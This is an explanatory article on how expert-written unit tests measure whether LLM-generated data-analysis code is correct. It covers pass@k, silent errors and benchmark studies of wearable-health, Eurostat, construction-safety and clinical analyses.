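# Unit tests written by domain experts as a measure of whether AI-generated code is correct

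## What it means for generated code to be correct

A large language model (LLM) can write a computer program from a description in ordinary language. Programmers use LLMs to build software, and other people use them to get answers from data, often without seeing any code. For example, when someone asks a health app whether exercise improves their sleep, an LLM may write a short program and run it on that person's records. If the program crashes, the user learns that something went wrong, but if it finishes and returns a wrong number, the user may not notice.

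*Executability* means that a program runs to the end without an error. A *specification* is the statement of what the code must do. *Functional correctness* means that a program returns what its specification requires for every input the specification covers. A *silent error* is a wrong result from a program that ran with no sign of failure.

Programmers usually look for silent errors with *unit tests*, short programs that call a piece of code on a chosen input and check the result. The person writing the test has to know the right result, which in data analysis takes more than programming skill. One approach is therefore to have domain experts write the tests and use them to measure how well a model writes code. Heydari, Gu and colleagues (2025) took this approach at Google in *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent*. Seven data scientists wrote 173 unit tests for the part of an experimental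 health assistant that analyses data from wearable devices.

### A small function and its test

Suppose a step counter stores one number per day, and stores Python's empty value, `None`, for any day without a reading. A programmer or a model has to complete this function:

```python
def mean_steps(steps):
    """Return the mean of the daily step counts in the list.
    A day without a reading is None and does not count.
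    If no day has a reading, return None."""
```

The header line and the description beneath it (the docstring) are the specification. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) treats a specification *S* as a set of pairs, each made of an input and an output allowed for it. A program meets *S* at an input *x* if it returns some *y* such that (*x*, *y*) is in *S*. If *x* appears in no pair, the program meets the specification whatever it does, even if it runs forever. One input can therefore have several correct outputs, as when a function must name the day with the most steps and two days tie. Likewise, nothing `mean_steps` does with a negative number is incorrect, since a negative number is not a step count and the docstring has no rule for it.

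A unit test for the function takes three lines:

```python
def test_missing_day():
    week = [8000, None, 10000]
    assert mean_steps(week) == 9000
```

The list `week` is the *fixture*, the input data that the test feeds to the code. (In the manual for unittest, Python's standard testing library, the word covers all the preparation a test needs, such as creating a temporary database.) The line that begins with `assert` is the *assertion*. It states what must be true of the result, and the test fails if it is false. All the tests for a task make up its *test suite*.

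A *test oracle* is whatever decides what the right result is, whether a known answer, a trusted program, a rule or a person. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define it as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour. William Howden, in a 1981 passage quoted by the software-testing site DevelopSense, listed tables, hand-calculated values and simulated results among the forms an oracle can take. Here the oracle is the person who got the figure of 9,000 by adding 8,000 to 10,000 and dividing by two. Hand arithmetic is impractical for a year of records spread over several tables, so the test writer can instead write a *reference solution*, a trusted implementation of the same task, and take the expected outputs from that. Any mistake in the reference solution then ends up in the tests.

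Finding the oracle is often harder than writing the rest of the test. In *GEM*, Celik and Mahmoud cite research in which developers struggled to decide both what to assert and which code to test.

### The ladder of checks

Generated code can pass a series of checks, each more demanding than the last. For each check, the table lists what a pass shows and gives a body for `mean_steps` that passes that check but no later one.

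| Check | What a pass shows | A program that stops here |
|---|---|---|
| It parses | The text is legal Python | `return average(steps)`, where no function `average` exists |
| It runs | No error occurred on this input | `return steps`, which hands back the whole list |
| Its output has the required form | The result is a number or `None`, as the docstring demands | `return sum(s or 0 for s in steps) / len(steps)`, which counts a missing day as zero steps |
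| Its output is right on the tested inputs | The result agrees with the oracle on each fixture | A version that keeps only the values for which `if s` holds, and averages those |
| Its output is right on all inputs | The program is functionally correct | None |

Checking that code parses and runs is easy because it requires no knowledge of the task. Barr and colleagues call a crash detector an *implicit* oracle because it relies on general knowledge, such as the fact that a crash is nearly always a fault. It therefore works for almost any program without a specification or an expert, but it can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one. A check of the output's form uses only the part of the specification that describes the type of the result. The program in the third row of the table passes all of these checks and returns 6,000 for the fixture above, a believable but wrong number of daily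 steps. Such errors are common enough in generated data analysis to need separate treatment.

The unit test catches that program because it returns 6,000 instead of 9,000. The test does not catch the version that filters with `if s`. That version correctly drops the missing day, but it also drops any day on which the wearer took no steps, because Python treats zero as false. It returns 9,000 on the fixture and passes. Given one day of 8,000 steps and one day of none, it returns 8,000 instead of 4,000. A second test containing a zero would catch the error.

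So a unit test reaches the fourth check but not the fifth. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, showed how wide the gap can be using a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, and at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. He concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes an exception for functions with so few possible inputs that somebody can try every one. Functions that take tables of personal data have far too many possible inputs for that, so how much evidence a passed suite provides depends on which inputs its author thought to include.

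### From comparing text to running tests

Early evaluations of generated code used scores borrowed from machine translation rather than running the code. The best known, BLEU, counts the short sequences of words that a candidate text shares with a reference text. *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics* (2025) describes how such scores treated code as if it were natural language. *Benchmarks and Metrics for Evaluations of Code Generation* (2024) explains that a later variant, CodeBLEU, combines BLEU with comparisons of the programs' syntax and data flow.

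All these scores measure resemblance to one reference solution, and resemblance is a poor guide to correctness. *On the Impacts of Contexts on Repository-Level Code Generation* (2024) gives the example of two snippets that differ by a single colon and score as nearly identical, though one may not parse. The same paper found that CodeBLEU tracked test results closely on average, with a correlation of 0.92, but that the scores of correct and incorrect solutions overlapped considerably. A text score might therefore rank models in roughly the right order and still be of little use for deciding whether a particular program is correct.

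Running tests avoids the comparison. *Benchmarks and Metrics for Evaluations of Code Generation* traces the change to Kulal and colleagues, who in 2019 counted a generated program as correct if it passed all its test cases. The HumanEval benchmark made this the norm. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) released it with OpenAI's code-writing model Codex in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. It consists of 164 Python problems, each with a function header, a docstring, a reference solution and an average of 7.7 unit tests. The paper compares some of the problems to simple software interview questions. The researchers wrote every problem by hand because the models had trained on much of the public code on GitHub, where solutions to many existing exercises were already available.

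Chen and colleagues dropped text similarity partly because a task has a vast number of correct programs, and no comparison with a single reference can recognise them all. They also found that the BLEU scores of Codex's correct and incorrect HumanEval answers overlapped heavily. They added that human developers, too, judge code by whether it passes tests. Unlike comparing text, running an untrusted program can damage the machine, so the team had to build a sandbox, an isolated environment in which to run the code.

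One HumanEval problem asks for the greatest common divisor of two integers. Arthur Bench's *Code Evaluation*, a manual page for a tool that compares language models, reproduces the problem's four assertions, which use the pairs 3 and 7, 10 and 15, 49 and 14, and 144 and 60. All eight numbers are positive, although the docstring covers integers in general. Both the textbook loop, written in Python, and Python's library function pass these tests, but for the pair 10 and −15 the loop returns −5 and the library function returns 5. A program that calls the library function but omits the line importing it fails all four tests, even if its approach is sound.

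HumanEval is no longer a useful test of leading models. According to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), they score 95% or more, and most of the remaining errors come from flaws in the dataset. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) includes even an enlarged version of it only to connect with earlier work. HumanEval's format remains useful, and Heydari and colleagues followed it when they turned each of their analysis plans into a function header and a docstring.

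### Counting solved problems: pass@k

A language model usually gives different answers to the same request, so one attempt per problem is a noisy measure. The standard score, *pass@k*, is the probability that at least one of *k* generated programs passes every unit test for its problem, averaged over the problems. Chen and colleagues estimate it by generating *n* programs for each problem, where *n* is at least *k*, and counting the number *c* that pass:

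$$\text{pass@}k = \underset{\text{problems}}{\text{mean}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the chance that *k* programs picked at random from the *n* are all wrong. Suppose a model writes five programs for one problem and two of them pass. For *k* = 1, the formula gives 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. For *k* = 2, three of the ten possible pairs contain only wrong programs, so the formula gives 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. If the benchmark has one other problem, and all five programs for it fail, pass@2 for the whole benchmark is the average of 0.7 and 0, which is 0.35. Estimating pass@2 for the first problem as 1 − (1 − 0.4)² gives 0.64 instead of 0.7, and Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased.

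The choice of *k* greatly affects the score, which for the largest Codex model rose from 28.8% at *k* = 1 to 72.3% at *k* = 100. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that already knows the tests choose the best of the *k* samples. A person who asks a health app a question has no such oracle and gets one program, so pass@1 is closer to that person's experience. Pass@k also assumes that each attempt takes little time and compute. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) argues that the method suits short, self-contained functions but not long tasks in which a model edits a whole code repository.

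Pass@k counts solved problems, so a program that fails one test out of eight gets no credit. Counting tests instead would give that program seven eighths. An earlier benchmark, APPS, reported both figures, but Chen and colleagues used only the stricter one. Heydari and colleagues reported the share of their 173 tests that passed. "Pass rate" can refer to either measure, and the two can differ widely for the same programs.

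### Who counts as a domain expert

The docstring of `mean_steps` specifies whether a day without a reading counts as zero, a decision that has little to do with programming and depends on why the reading is missing. The day should be left out of the average if the watch was on its charger, but should count as zero if the device records nothing when its wearer sits still. A competent programmer who does not know the device could write either version and a flawless test for it.

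A domain expert here is a person who knows which analysis is right for the given question and data, whether or not they are a professional tester. Barr and colleagues, writing about software engineering, similarly hold that where no automatic oracle is adequate, the last source of judgement is a human who may know the informal expectations, norms and facts of the field.

The field a domain expert should come from depends on what the code has to do. Heydari and colleagues recruited seven people with five to ten years of experience in data science, who wrote the docstrings, reference solutions and tests. (The overview table in the same paper lists the human evaluators for this task as software engineers.) The seven recruits had to judge whether code carried out a given statistical plan correctly, which is a job for a data scientist. Their experience doesn't make them qualified to judge whether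 a resting heart rate of 48 is a concern, which is a question for a physician.

### Measuring a model and debugging a program

Most unit tests exist to improve a particular program. A developer runs them, repairs the code if any fail, and runs them again until they all pass. When evaluators use unit tests to measure a model, they report the failures instead of repairing the code, and the score describes the model that wrote it.

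Frankl and colleagues make a related distinction between *debug testing*, which looks for defects to remove, and *operational testing*, which estimates how reliable a program already is. They argue that to estimate reliability, the inputs must follow the distribution that the program will meet in use. Debug testing can instead focus on the inputs most likely to cause failures. Expert-written suites of the kind discussed here mix the two, because the experts deliberately pick awkward inputs, as debuggers do, and then report the outcome as a score. A model with a pass rate of 75% on such a suite may therefore be correct more often or less often than that in ordinary use, depending on how frequently the awkward cases occur.

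Tests can also be used to help a model reach its answer, which changes what the score measures. Each APPS problem comes with three worked examples in its description. Codex solved 4.1% of the introductory problems with a single attempt. When Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 programs per problem and first discarded those that failed the three examples, the figure rose to 22.8%. The remaining tests were still a fair check because the model had not seen them. Programming contests keep their judging tests hidden for the same reason. Heydari and colleagues let their system retry up to five times after a failed execution, using the error message as a guide, so their scores after retries partly reflect debugging. Their main comparison uses the first attempt.

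## Code that runs and gives the wrong answer

Suppose a wearable device's records sit in a table called `days`, with one row per day. Its owner asks how long they sleep, on average, on days when they take at least 10,000 steps. In pandas, a widely used Python library for tables, the first line below answers the question and the other five do not:

```python
days[days["steps"] >= 10000]["minutes_asleep"].mean()   # right
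days[days["steps"] >= 10000]["minutes_in_bed"].mean()   # wrong column
days[days["steps"] > 10000]["minutes_asleep"].mean()    # omits days of exactly 10,000
days["minutes_asleep"].mean()                           # no filter
days[days["steps"] >= 10000]["minutes_asleep"].sum()    # a total, not an average
days[days["steps"] >= 10000]["minutes_slept"].mean()    # no such column
```

Only the last line stops with an error. The total would probably look odd to the person who asked, but the other three wrong lines each return a believable amount of sleep for one night.

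In data work, wrong programs often run without crashing, so a clean run is not strong evidence of correctness. Most wrong choices of column, filter, unit or statistical test are legal operations, which usually return well-formed output, and an ordinary run usually doesn't check that output against the question.

### Why wrong analyses often run

A Python interpreter can detect that an operation is impossible on the given data, but not that it is the wrong operation for the question. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives examples from ordinary business and clinical work that all run without errors: a database query that groups records by the wrong key, a query that omits a required exclusion, and code that selects patients by visit date instead of diagnosis date.

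Some mistakes do make code crash. In *ArrivalBench*, Kothari (2026) had eleven models write data pipelines, which are programs that update a table each time new records arrive. Kothari then ran each pipeline on records that came late, twice, out of order, after a crash, or as a backfill of older data. All five disturbances led to wrong tables without any error message. A sixth, a change in the table's columns, never did, because a program stops at once if it names a column that does not exist yet. Code that misinterprets what data mean therefore runs and gives wrong answers, but many mistakes about what data are called make it crash.

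Wrong output also tends to have the right form. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to place two top-five rankings side by side. It merged them without specifying which rows matched, so the code paired every row of one with every row of the other and returned a tidy 25-row table. In another run, joining two tables silently dropped a whole year. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) reports a text search for a book's year of publication that matched part of its ISBN instead. Such errors are easier to notice when the user knows roughly what the answer should look like, as a reader expecting five rows would notice 25, but people often ask a question because they don't know what to expect.

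In an ordinary run, there is no known right answer to compare the output with. Developers can add some checking, such as having a language model review the work as it proceeds. DS-STAR, a data-science agent, does this by repeatedly checking its plan against its code and results. Yan and colleagues ran it using DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 1,054 tasks from three data-analysis benchmarks, and it scored zero on 580. They audited those runs and found that 405 (69.8%) had delivered a normal-looking wrong result without reporting a failure.

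DS-STAR delivered no answer for 84 tasks, and silent errors made up 41.8% of the answers it did deliver. The full share may be higher, because the audit left out flawed answers that earned partial credit. The most common fault was the wrong scope or selection of data (17.6% of delivered answers), followed by wrong transformations (12.4%). Review by a language model evidently does not eliminate these errors.

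### The Eurostat benchmark

Necula (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, measured the gap between code that runs and code that gives the right answer, using public data with known answers. Eurostat, the statistical office of the European Union, publishes tables with several dimensions, such as country, year and unit, and uses short codes for the categories in each. A program must pick the right codes to extract the right data. If it picks the total population instead of the labour force, or GDP at current prices instead of GDP adjusted for inflation, it still returns a number, but the wrong one.

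The benchmark consists of 30 requests in English for statistics such as the gap between women's and men's unemployment rates, household consumption as a share of GDP, and the use of AI by businesses of different sizes. Seventeen require a ranking or a transformation such as a difference or an average. Every request names the dataset, so the model does not have to find it. Necula computed the right answers from copies of seven datasets saved on 31 August 2026, and confirmed that the live service returned the same figures when the generated programs queried it.

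Claude Sonnet 5, with its "thinking" mode switched off, wrote Python programs for all 30 requests under four conditions. Necula ran the experiment three times, for 90 runs per condition and 360 in total. An answer counted as exactly correct only if the program ran and printed valid output, and the dataset, filters, shape of the result, values and unit were all right. A program that ran and printed valid output but got any of those five things wrong counted as a silent error.

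In the *task only* condition, the model received the request, the name of the dataset and the required output format. The *metadata* condition added a card listing the dataset's dimensions, codes and units. The other two conditions also supplied the card and allowed up to two more attempts if a program failed to run or printed invalid output. In *error messages*, the model received a description of what had gone wrong. In *blind retry*, it received the original request again, with no sign that anything had failed.

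| Condition | Attempts allowed | Program ran | Exactly correct | Silent errors among programs that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 1 | 78.9% | 27.8% | 64.8% |
| Metadata | 1 | 76.7% | 51.1% | 33.3% |
| Metadata and error messages | 3 | 100% | 76.7% | 23.3% |
| Metadata and blind retry | 3 | 96.7% | 76.7% | 20.7% |

In the most basic condition, nearly four in five programs ran, but little more than a quarter were exactly correct. Adding the metadata card raised exact correctness by 23.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.9 to 37.8), while the share of programs that ran fell slightly. Measuring only whether programs ran would therefore not have shown the improvement.

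Necula also classified every run by the first requirement it failed:

| Condition (90 runs each) | Exactly correct | Wrong filters | Wrong shape | Wrong unit | Wrong values | Rejected by the safety checker | Crash or invalid output | Failure of the model service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 25 | 39 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| Metadata | 46 | 4 | 10 | 7 | 2 | 15 | 6 | 0 |
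| Metadata and error messages | 69 | 2 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Metadata and blind retry | 69 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Wrong filters account for 39 of the 46 silent errors in the task-only condition, and the card almost eliminated them. Wrong shapes and units became more common, perhaps partly because programs that would previously have failed on their filters now got far enough to fail on something else. Some answers with the wrong shape or unit may have contained figures that a careful reader could still use, so the remaining silent errors are probably less harmful on average than the wrong filters were. (An earlier run, which left part of the output format unstated, gave lower scores for that reason.)

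Other studies disagree about which mistakes are most common. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) classified 790 wrong values from data agents and traced most of them to using the wrong slice of data or drawing wrong conclusions from documents and the web, not to arithmetic. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* reports that agents usually found the right data but planned or programmed the computation badly, though its categories came from 30 failed runs on a single dataset of book reviews. The mix of errors depends heavily on what the model is told about the data, which may be one reason for the disagreement. In the Eurostat figures, the same model on the same tasks went from mostly filter errors to mostly errors of shape and unit once it had a list of codes.

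Necula's counts also make it possible to calculate how much a clean run is worth as evidence. By Bayes' rule, learning that a program ran multiplies the odds that it is correct by

$$\frac{P(\text{runs}\mid\text{correct})}{P(\text{runs}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

A correct program always runs, but 46 of the 65 outputs that were not exactly correct in the task-only condition also ran. A correct program was therefore only about 1.4 times as likely to run as an incorrect one, and learning that a program ran raises the chance that it is correct from 27.8% to 35.2%. With error messages and retries, all 21 wrong programs ran, so a clean run provides no information about correctness. A clean run becomes weaker evidence of correctness as a system gets better at avoiding crashes.

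These percentages describe one model on 30 tasks, and the three repetitions of each task are not independent. Naming the dataset made the tasks easier than many real questions, and switching off the model's thinking probably made its programs worse. The rates could differ a good deal in another setting, but the calculation about crashes applies wherever wrong programs run nearly as often as right ones.

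### Whether error messages and retries solve the problem

When a program fails, coding agents usually read the error message, revise the program and run it again, as the Google health agent does. Testing only the first attempt may therefore understate what an agent can achieve. The Eurostat results partly support this, because allowing retries raised exact correctness from 51.1% to 76.7%.

However, the error messages themselves made no measurable difference. Retrying with them and retrying without them both gave 69 exactly correct answers out of 90, and each method succeeded in 12 cases where the other failed. Retrying without them took slightly fewer attempts, an average of 1.19 per run compared with 1.23. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in exact correctness runs from −12.2 to 13.3 points, so a modest benefit or harm remains possible.

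In the condition with error messages, 20 of the 90 runs failed at first and were retried. All 20 ended with a program that ran, but only 14 of those programs were exactly correct, so the retries turned six visible failures into silent errors. The other 15 silent errors in this condition came from programs that ran the first time and so produced no error message to prompt a retry.

Part of the gain from retries also comes from a rule of the experiment. In the metadata condition, the safety checker rejected 15 programs for importing `sys`, a standard Python module, and those runs had no retries. Without that rule, a system would have had fewer failures to recover from.

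Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, made a similar comparison with much richer feedback. Verma tested three Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on 378 short Python tasks. After a failed test, a model either received the original task again or saw its failed program together with the input, the expected value and the value it had returned. For the smallest model, up to eight rounds with this feedback raised the share of solved tasks from 56.6% to 68.8%, while retrying with only the original task raised it to 74.9%.

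Verma attributes the difference to anchoring. Models given their own failed program returned a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when they started afresh. At 7 billion parameters, the two methods scored about the same, 81.0% with feedback and 82.0% without. Among the models tested, those with better first attempts had a smaller penalty from feedback, so these results give no reason to expect feedback to harm much larger models. They do show that comparing a repair loop with a single attempt overstates the benefit of feedback, because some of the gain comes from trying again.

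Verma's retries could also correct programs that ran but gave wrong answers, because a failed unit test triggered them, whereas only a crash or malformed output triggered Necula's.

Information supplied before the first attempt may help as much as feedback after a failure. The Eurostat metadata card is one example. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) similarly found that, for programs that control robots, fixed guidance given from the start led to about the same overall success as guidance chosen to match each failure, and used fewer tokens (units of text) per solved task.

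Feedback helps more when it draws on the data themselves. Yan and colleagues built RADAR, a system that checks an agent's operations against what it has already observed in the tables. For example, if a column contains only the values "USA" and "Canada", RADAR rejects a filter for "United States" and returns the list of actual values. It checks this only when it has seen every value in the column, because a partial preview could have missed one. It also rejects the kind of merge that produced the 25-row table.

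RADAR made 289 silent errors on the 1,054 tasks, compared with 405 for DS-STAR. With its runtime checks switched off, RADAR made 377, so the checks account for much of the improvement. They worked best on transformation errors, which fell from 12.4% to 3.7% of delivered answers. Errors of scope or selection fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. Choosing the wrong subset of the data often doesn't contradict anything in the tables, so detecting it requires knowing what the question meant.

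A warning in the prompt can also make errors easier to see without removing many of them. When Kothari warned Claude Sonnet 5 about late and repeated records, its silent failure rate on the pipeline tasks fell from 48.2% to 10.5%, but its crash rate rose from 9.0% to 37.0%. Total failures fell only from 51.0% to 44.0%. The change still helps the user, who finds out about a crash at once.

### Safety calculations, survey data and clinical research

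Silent errors also appear in other fields, at rates that depend on the models and the standard of correctness. Uddin (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding the Future?*, studied scripts of the kind a construction worker might request from a chatbot, such as a calculator for the load on a scaffold. A language model wrote 150 requests in the style of a safety manager, a foreman or a labourer, and GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote a script for every request. Of the 450 scripts, 384 (85.3%) ran, and 174 of those (45.3%) applied US workplace safety rules incorrectly.

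| Model | Scripts that ran | Silent failures among scripts that ran |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.7% | 56.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.3% | 41.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.0% | 35.3% |

The model whose scripts ran most often also had the highest rate of silent failure. In one example from the dataset, a foreman asked whether some scaffold planks would hold two men. The recorded script compared the men's combined weight of 360 pounds with a plank strength of 500 pounds and output that the planks were safe. The rules require a plank to bear four times the intended load, which here is 1,440 pounds.

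Another script correctly rejected a guardrail as too weak, but only because its calculation used a fairly heavy person leaning on the rail. It never compared the rail with the legal minimum, and would have accepted the same rail for anyone under about 51 kilograms. Uddin counts this as a silent failure even though the output was correct. The measure therefore includes more than wrong results, and is closer to functional correctness, which concerns all inputs.

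The construction figures have some limitations. The models were instructed to make up realistic values for any missing information so that the scripts could run unattended. Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged the scripts without being given the text of the regulations. Two software developers graded a sample of 90 scripts and agreed closely with Gemini (Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.84), but neither was a safety specialist. The three models that wrote the scripts are also small and much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026.

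In *Agentic coding without the cloud*, Nixon, Wright and colleagues (2026) followed silent errors from data preparation into the results of a study. They gave eight openly available models 20 tasks from Next Steps, a survey that has followed a group of young people in England since they were 14. The models had to produce 102 clean variables, such as income and ethnicity, from the raw answers. Experienced researchers had already prepared the same variables, so a program could check the models' tables against theirs cell by cell.

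The best model, Gemma 4 31B, produced 85.9% of the variables correctly, and the weakest one that completed any task, Ministral 3 14B, produced 52.6%. Ministral still created 95.4% of the variables requested, so checking that the columns existed would have caught few of its errors. In its income variable, it coded a set of missing answers as 1 instead of −1, and the script ran without a warning. When Nixon and colleagues used that variable in a regression, the error reversed the sign of the estimated difference in income between people who were in paid work at 19 and everyone else, from −£38.64 to +£10.60.

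The same regressions run on Gemma's data produced exactly the researchers' results, even though some variables in that data had failed the cell-by-cell comparison. The study doesn't report an overall rate of silent errors, but it shows that their effect on a conclusion can range from none to a change of sign.

In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (Journal of Medical Internet Research, September 2026), Wu, Fu and colleagues found little support for the idea that an expert can review the analysis plan instead of reading the code. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 data on 7,802 eyes from a published study of treatment for an eye disease and compared its work with the original analysis. The 27 runs used three versions of the Claude app and three levels of instruction. In nine runs, the model had to write a statistical plan from a short description of the aims and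 then carry it out.

All nine plans specified the right statistical methods, but the two most detailed ones led to some of the worst code. One script treated a continuous measure of eyesight as a set of categories and crashed. The other included a variable that its plan excluded, which changed the main estimate from 1.434 to 1.329. The code from the least specific plan selected the right group of patients and gave an estimate of 1.427.

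Seven of the nine runs lost 184 of the 5,978 eyes that belonged in one analysis. In at least six of them, the cause was a strict inequality where the original code had used a non-strict one, the same mistake as writing `> 10000` for "at least 10,000". The loss barely affected the main result, a median time of 2.03 to 2.04 years in every completed run, so a reader could not have detected it there. When Wu and colleagues asked the model about the published study without giving it any files, it could give the correct figure of 5,978, but its reports repeated the 5,794 that its code had produced.

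In another nine runs, Wu and colleagues supplied a full plan themselves. Seven of the eight runs that finished had the right number of eyes, but several included the variable the plan excluded. One run split the records into 83,088 rows instead of 35,949. This raised its concordance, a measure of how well a model ranks patients by outcome, from 0.749 to 0.867, so the faulty analysis looked better than the correct one. The study shows that code still needs checking after its plan is approved, but with one dataset and nine model-written plans, it cannot establish that good plans never help.

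### How far the results apply to stronger models

Stronger models make fewer silent errors on the same tasks, but a clean run does not show which models those are. In Kothari's experiment, each model could revise its pipeline up to twice until it passed a test on one fixed set of records. Ten of the eleven models passed in at least 97.9% of cases. Kothari then ran the same pipelines on late, repeated and reordered records, and calculated the share of previously passing pipelines that now gave a wrong table without crashing. The rate was 7.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 16.7% for Claude Opus 5, 48.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 73.7% for Qwen3-Coder-Next. For Codestral, the one model that often failed the first test, the rate was 79.2%.

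Kothari designed the 40 tasks to provoke errors of this kind, so the rates do not describe everyday use. The comparison between models is more informative. The two best models were clearly ahead of the next group, even though the fixed test had given all of them nearly perfect scores. People also write code with silent errors. Four practising engineers who attempted five of the tasks wrote pipelines that failed, mostly on records that arrived out of order, which the models handled well.

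Even the best of these models still fail many harder tasks. In *Argo-Bench*, Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues (2026) simulated a New York food delivery company with 81 million orders in a database of 235 tables, and set 210 tasks such as forecasting costs and banning fraudulent accounts. Because they had generated the data, they knew facts that the database did not reveal, including which couriers had stolen orders. They tested 14 models available in September 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, averaging 59.5 points out of 100 and scoring 95 or more on 34.8% of the tasks. Nine of the models averaged below 35. These scores do not separate silent errors from other failures, but Tomitsuka and colleagues report that models often analysed the wrong quantity or optimised for the wrong objective, and code with either mistake can run without crashing.

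## What expert-written tests check: edge cases, data transformations and statistical logic

Working out the right result of a wearable-data analysis can require knowing how a device records sleep, how many days a comparison needs, and which statistical test suits the data. The seven data scientists recruited by Heydari and colleagues put this kind of knowledge into the 173 tests of the wearable-data suite. Some tests cover edge cases, such as too little data. Others cover data transformations, such as filtering and joining tables, or statistical logic, such as the choice of statistical test.

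### How the suite is organised

To build the suite, Heydari and colleagues collected 1,370 real health questions from sources including Google Search and the Fitbit user forum. Language models wrote analysis plans for 100 of them, and ten data scientists rated the resulting 141 question-plan pairs. The seven test writers then received 25 of the highly rated pairs.

Each pair became one test suite with its own docstring and reference solution. The suites average about seven tests, with more for more complicated questions. The work took 75 hours. Heydari and colleagues kept the same 173 tests in the version of the paper that *Nature* published in October 2026, and released the benchmark.

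The functions work on three tables. The daily summary has one row per day, with columns such as steps, minutes of sleep, bedtime and resting heart rate. The activities table has one row for each recorded walk, run or other workout. The population table gives percentiles for each age group and gender, so a program can compare the user with similar people.

Each plan specifies what its question means before anyone writes code. "Activity", for example, could mean steps, workouts or time spent with a raised heart rate. The tests check whether the code follows the plan's definition, so a program can pass all of them even if the plan is unsuitable. Heydari and colleagues scored the plans separately, using a rubric.

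### A question about short nights

The paper prints examples from one of the 25 suites, in which the user asks how active they are after sleeping for under four hours "the night before". The plan compares days after short nights with days after longer ones and requires at least 30 days in each group. It measures activity by steps and by active zone minutes, which are minutes with a heart rate above a level that depends on the person's age and resting heart rate. It then compares the groups with a statistical test chosen according to how the data are distributed.

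The function below is a simplified example of such an analysis, not the experts' reference solution. It covers only steps and assumes that each row of the daily summary pairs a day with the night that follows it.

```python
import pandas as pd
from scipy.stats import mannwhitneyu, shapiro, ttest_ind

def analysis(days):
    next_steps = days["steps"].shift(-1, freq="D")
    pairs = pd.DataFrame({"sleep": days["sleep_minutes"],
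                          "steps": next_steps}).dropna()
    short = pairs[pairs["sleep"] < 240]["steps"]
    other = pairs[pairs["sleep"] >= 240]["steps"]
    if min(len(short), len(other)) < 30:
        return "Insufficient data"
    normal = shapiro(short).pvalue > 0.05 and shapiro(other).pvalue > 0.05
    if normal:
        test, name = ttest_ind, "t-test"
    else:
        test, name = mannwhitneyu, "Mann-Whitney U"
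    return {"short": short.mean(), "other": other.mean(),
            "test_used": name, "p_value": test(short, other).pvalue}
```

`shift` moves each day's steps back by one date to line them up with the previous night's sleep. `dropna` then removes any night without a matching step count. The limit of 240 minutes is four hours. `shapiro` runs the Shapiro-Wilk test, a common check of whether a sample could have come from a normal distribution (the bell curve).

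Small changes to this function produce wrong programs that still run and return believable answers. Each one described below fails one kind of test and should pass the others.

### Edge cases: too few days

The published edge-case test uses five days of data, with sleep of 400, 300, 200, 450 and 350 minutes and step counts of 8,000, 7,000, 6,000, 9,000 and 8,500. Only one night is shorter than four hours. The test passes only if the function returns a fixed message that the data are insufficient because one or both groups have fewer than 30 days, so any numerical answer fails.

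Suppose a model leaves out the minimum. On the five-day fixture, the Shapiro-Wilk test receives a group with one value, although it needs at least three, and older versions of the SciPy library stop with an error. An obvious repair is to skip the normality check for small groups:

```python
    normal = (min(len(short), len(other)) >= 3
              and shapiro(short).pvalue > 0.05
              and shapiro(other).pvalue > 0.05)
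```

With this line and no minimum, the program runs. It reports 9,000 steps after short nights and an average of 7,167 after the others, which suggests that the user is more active after sleeping badly, but the first figure comes from a single day. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if only chance were at work, is 0.5. That is the lowest p-value the Mann-Whitney U test can return when comparing one value with three, so it could not have detected a difference of any size. On a table with plenty of days in both groups, the repaired program gives the same output as the correct one, so only the edge-case test catches the missing minimum.

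An agent that retries after an error could easily make this repair, because the error message mentions sample size but doesn't indicate that the right response is to refuse.

The knowledge behind the test is that an average of a few days is a poor guide to a person's habits. The uncertainty of an average, its standard error, is

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where *s* is the standard deviation of the daily values and *n* is the number of days. If someone's daily steps have a standard deviation of 3,000, the standard error is 3,000 steps for one day and about 550 for 30 days. Nothing special happens at exactly 30, which is a rule of thumb. An example in the health agent's own planning prompt asks for only five activities in each period. Once a plan has fixed a number, though, the code has to respect it.

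For some questions, there is usually too little data. A person who sleeps less than four hours about once a fortnight has about 26 such nights in a year, the default period in the planning prompt. The correct response for that person is to refuse to answer, even after a full year of wearing the device.

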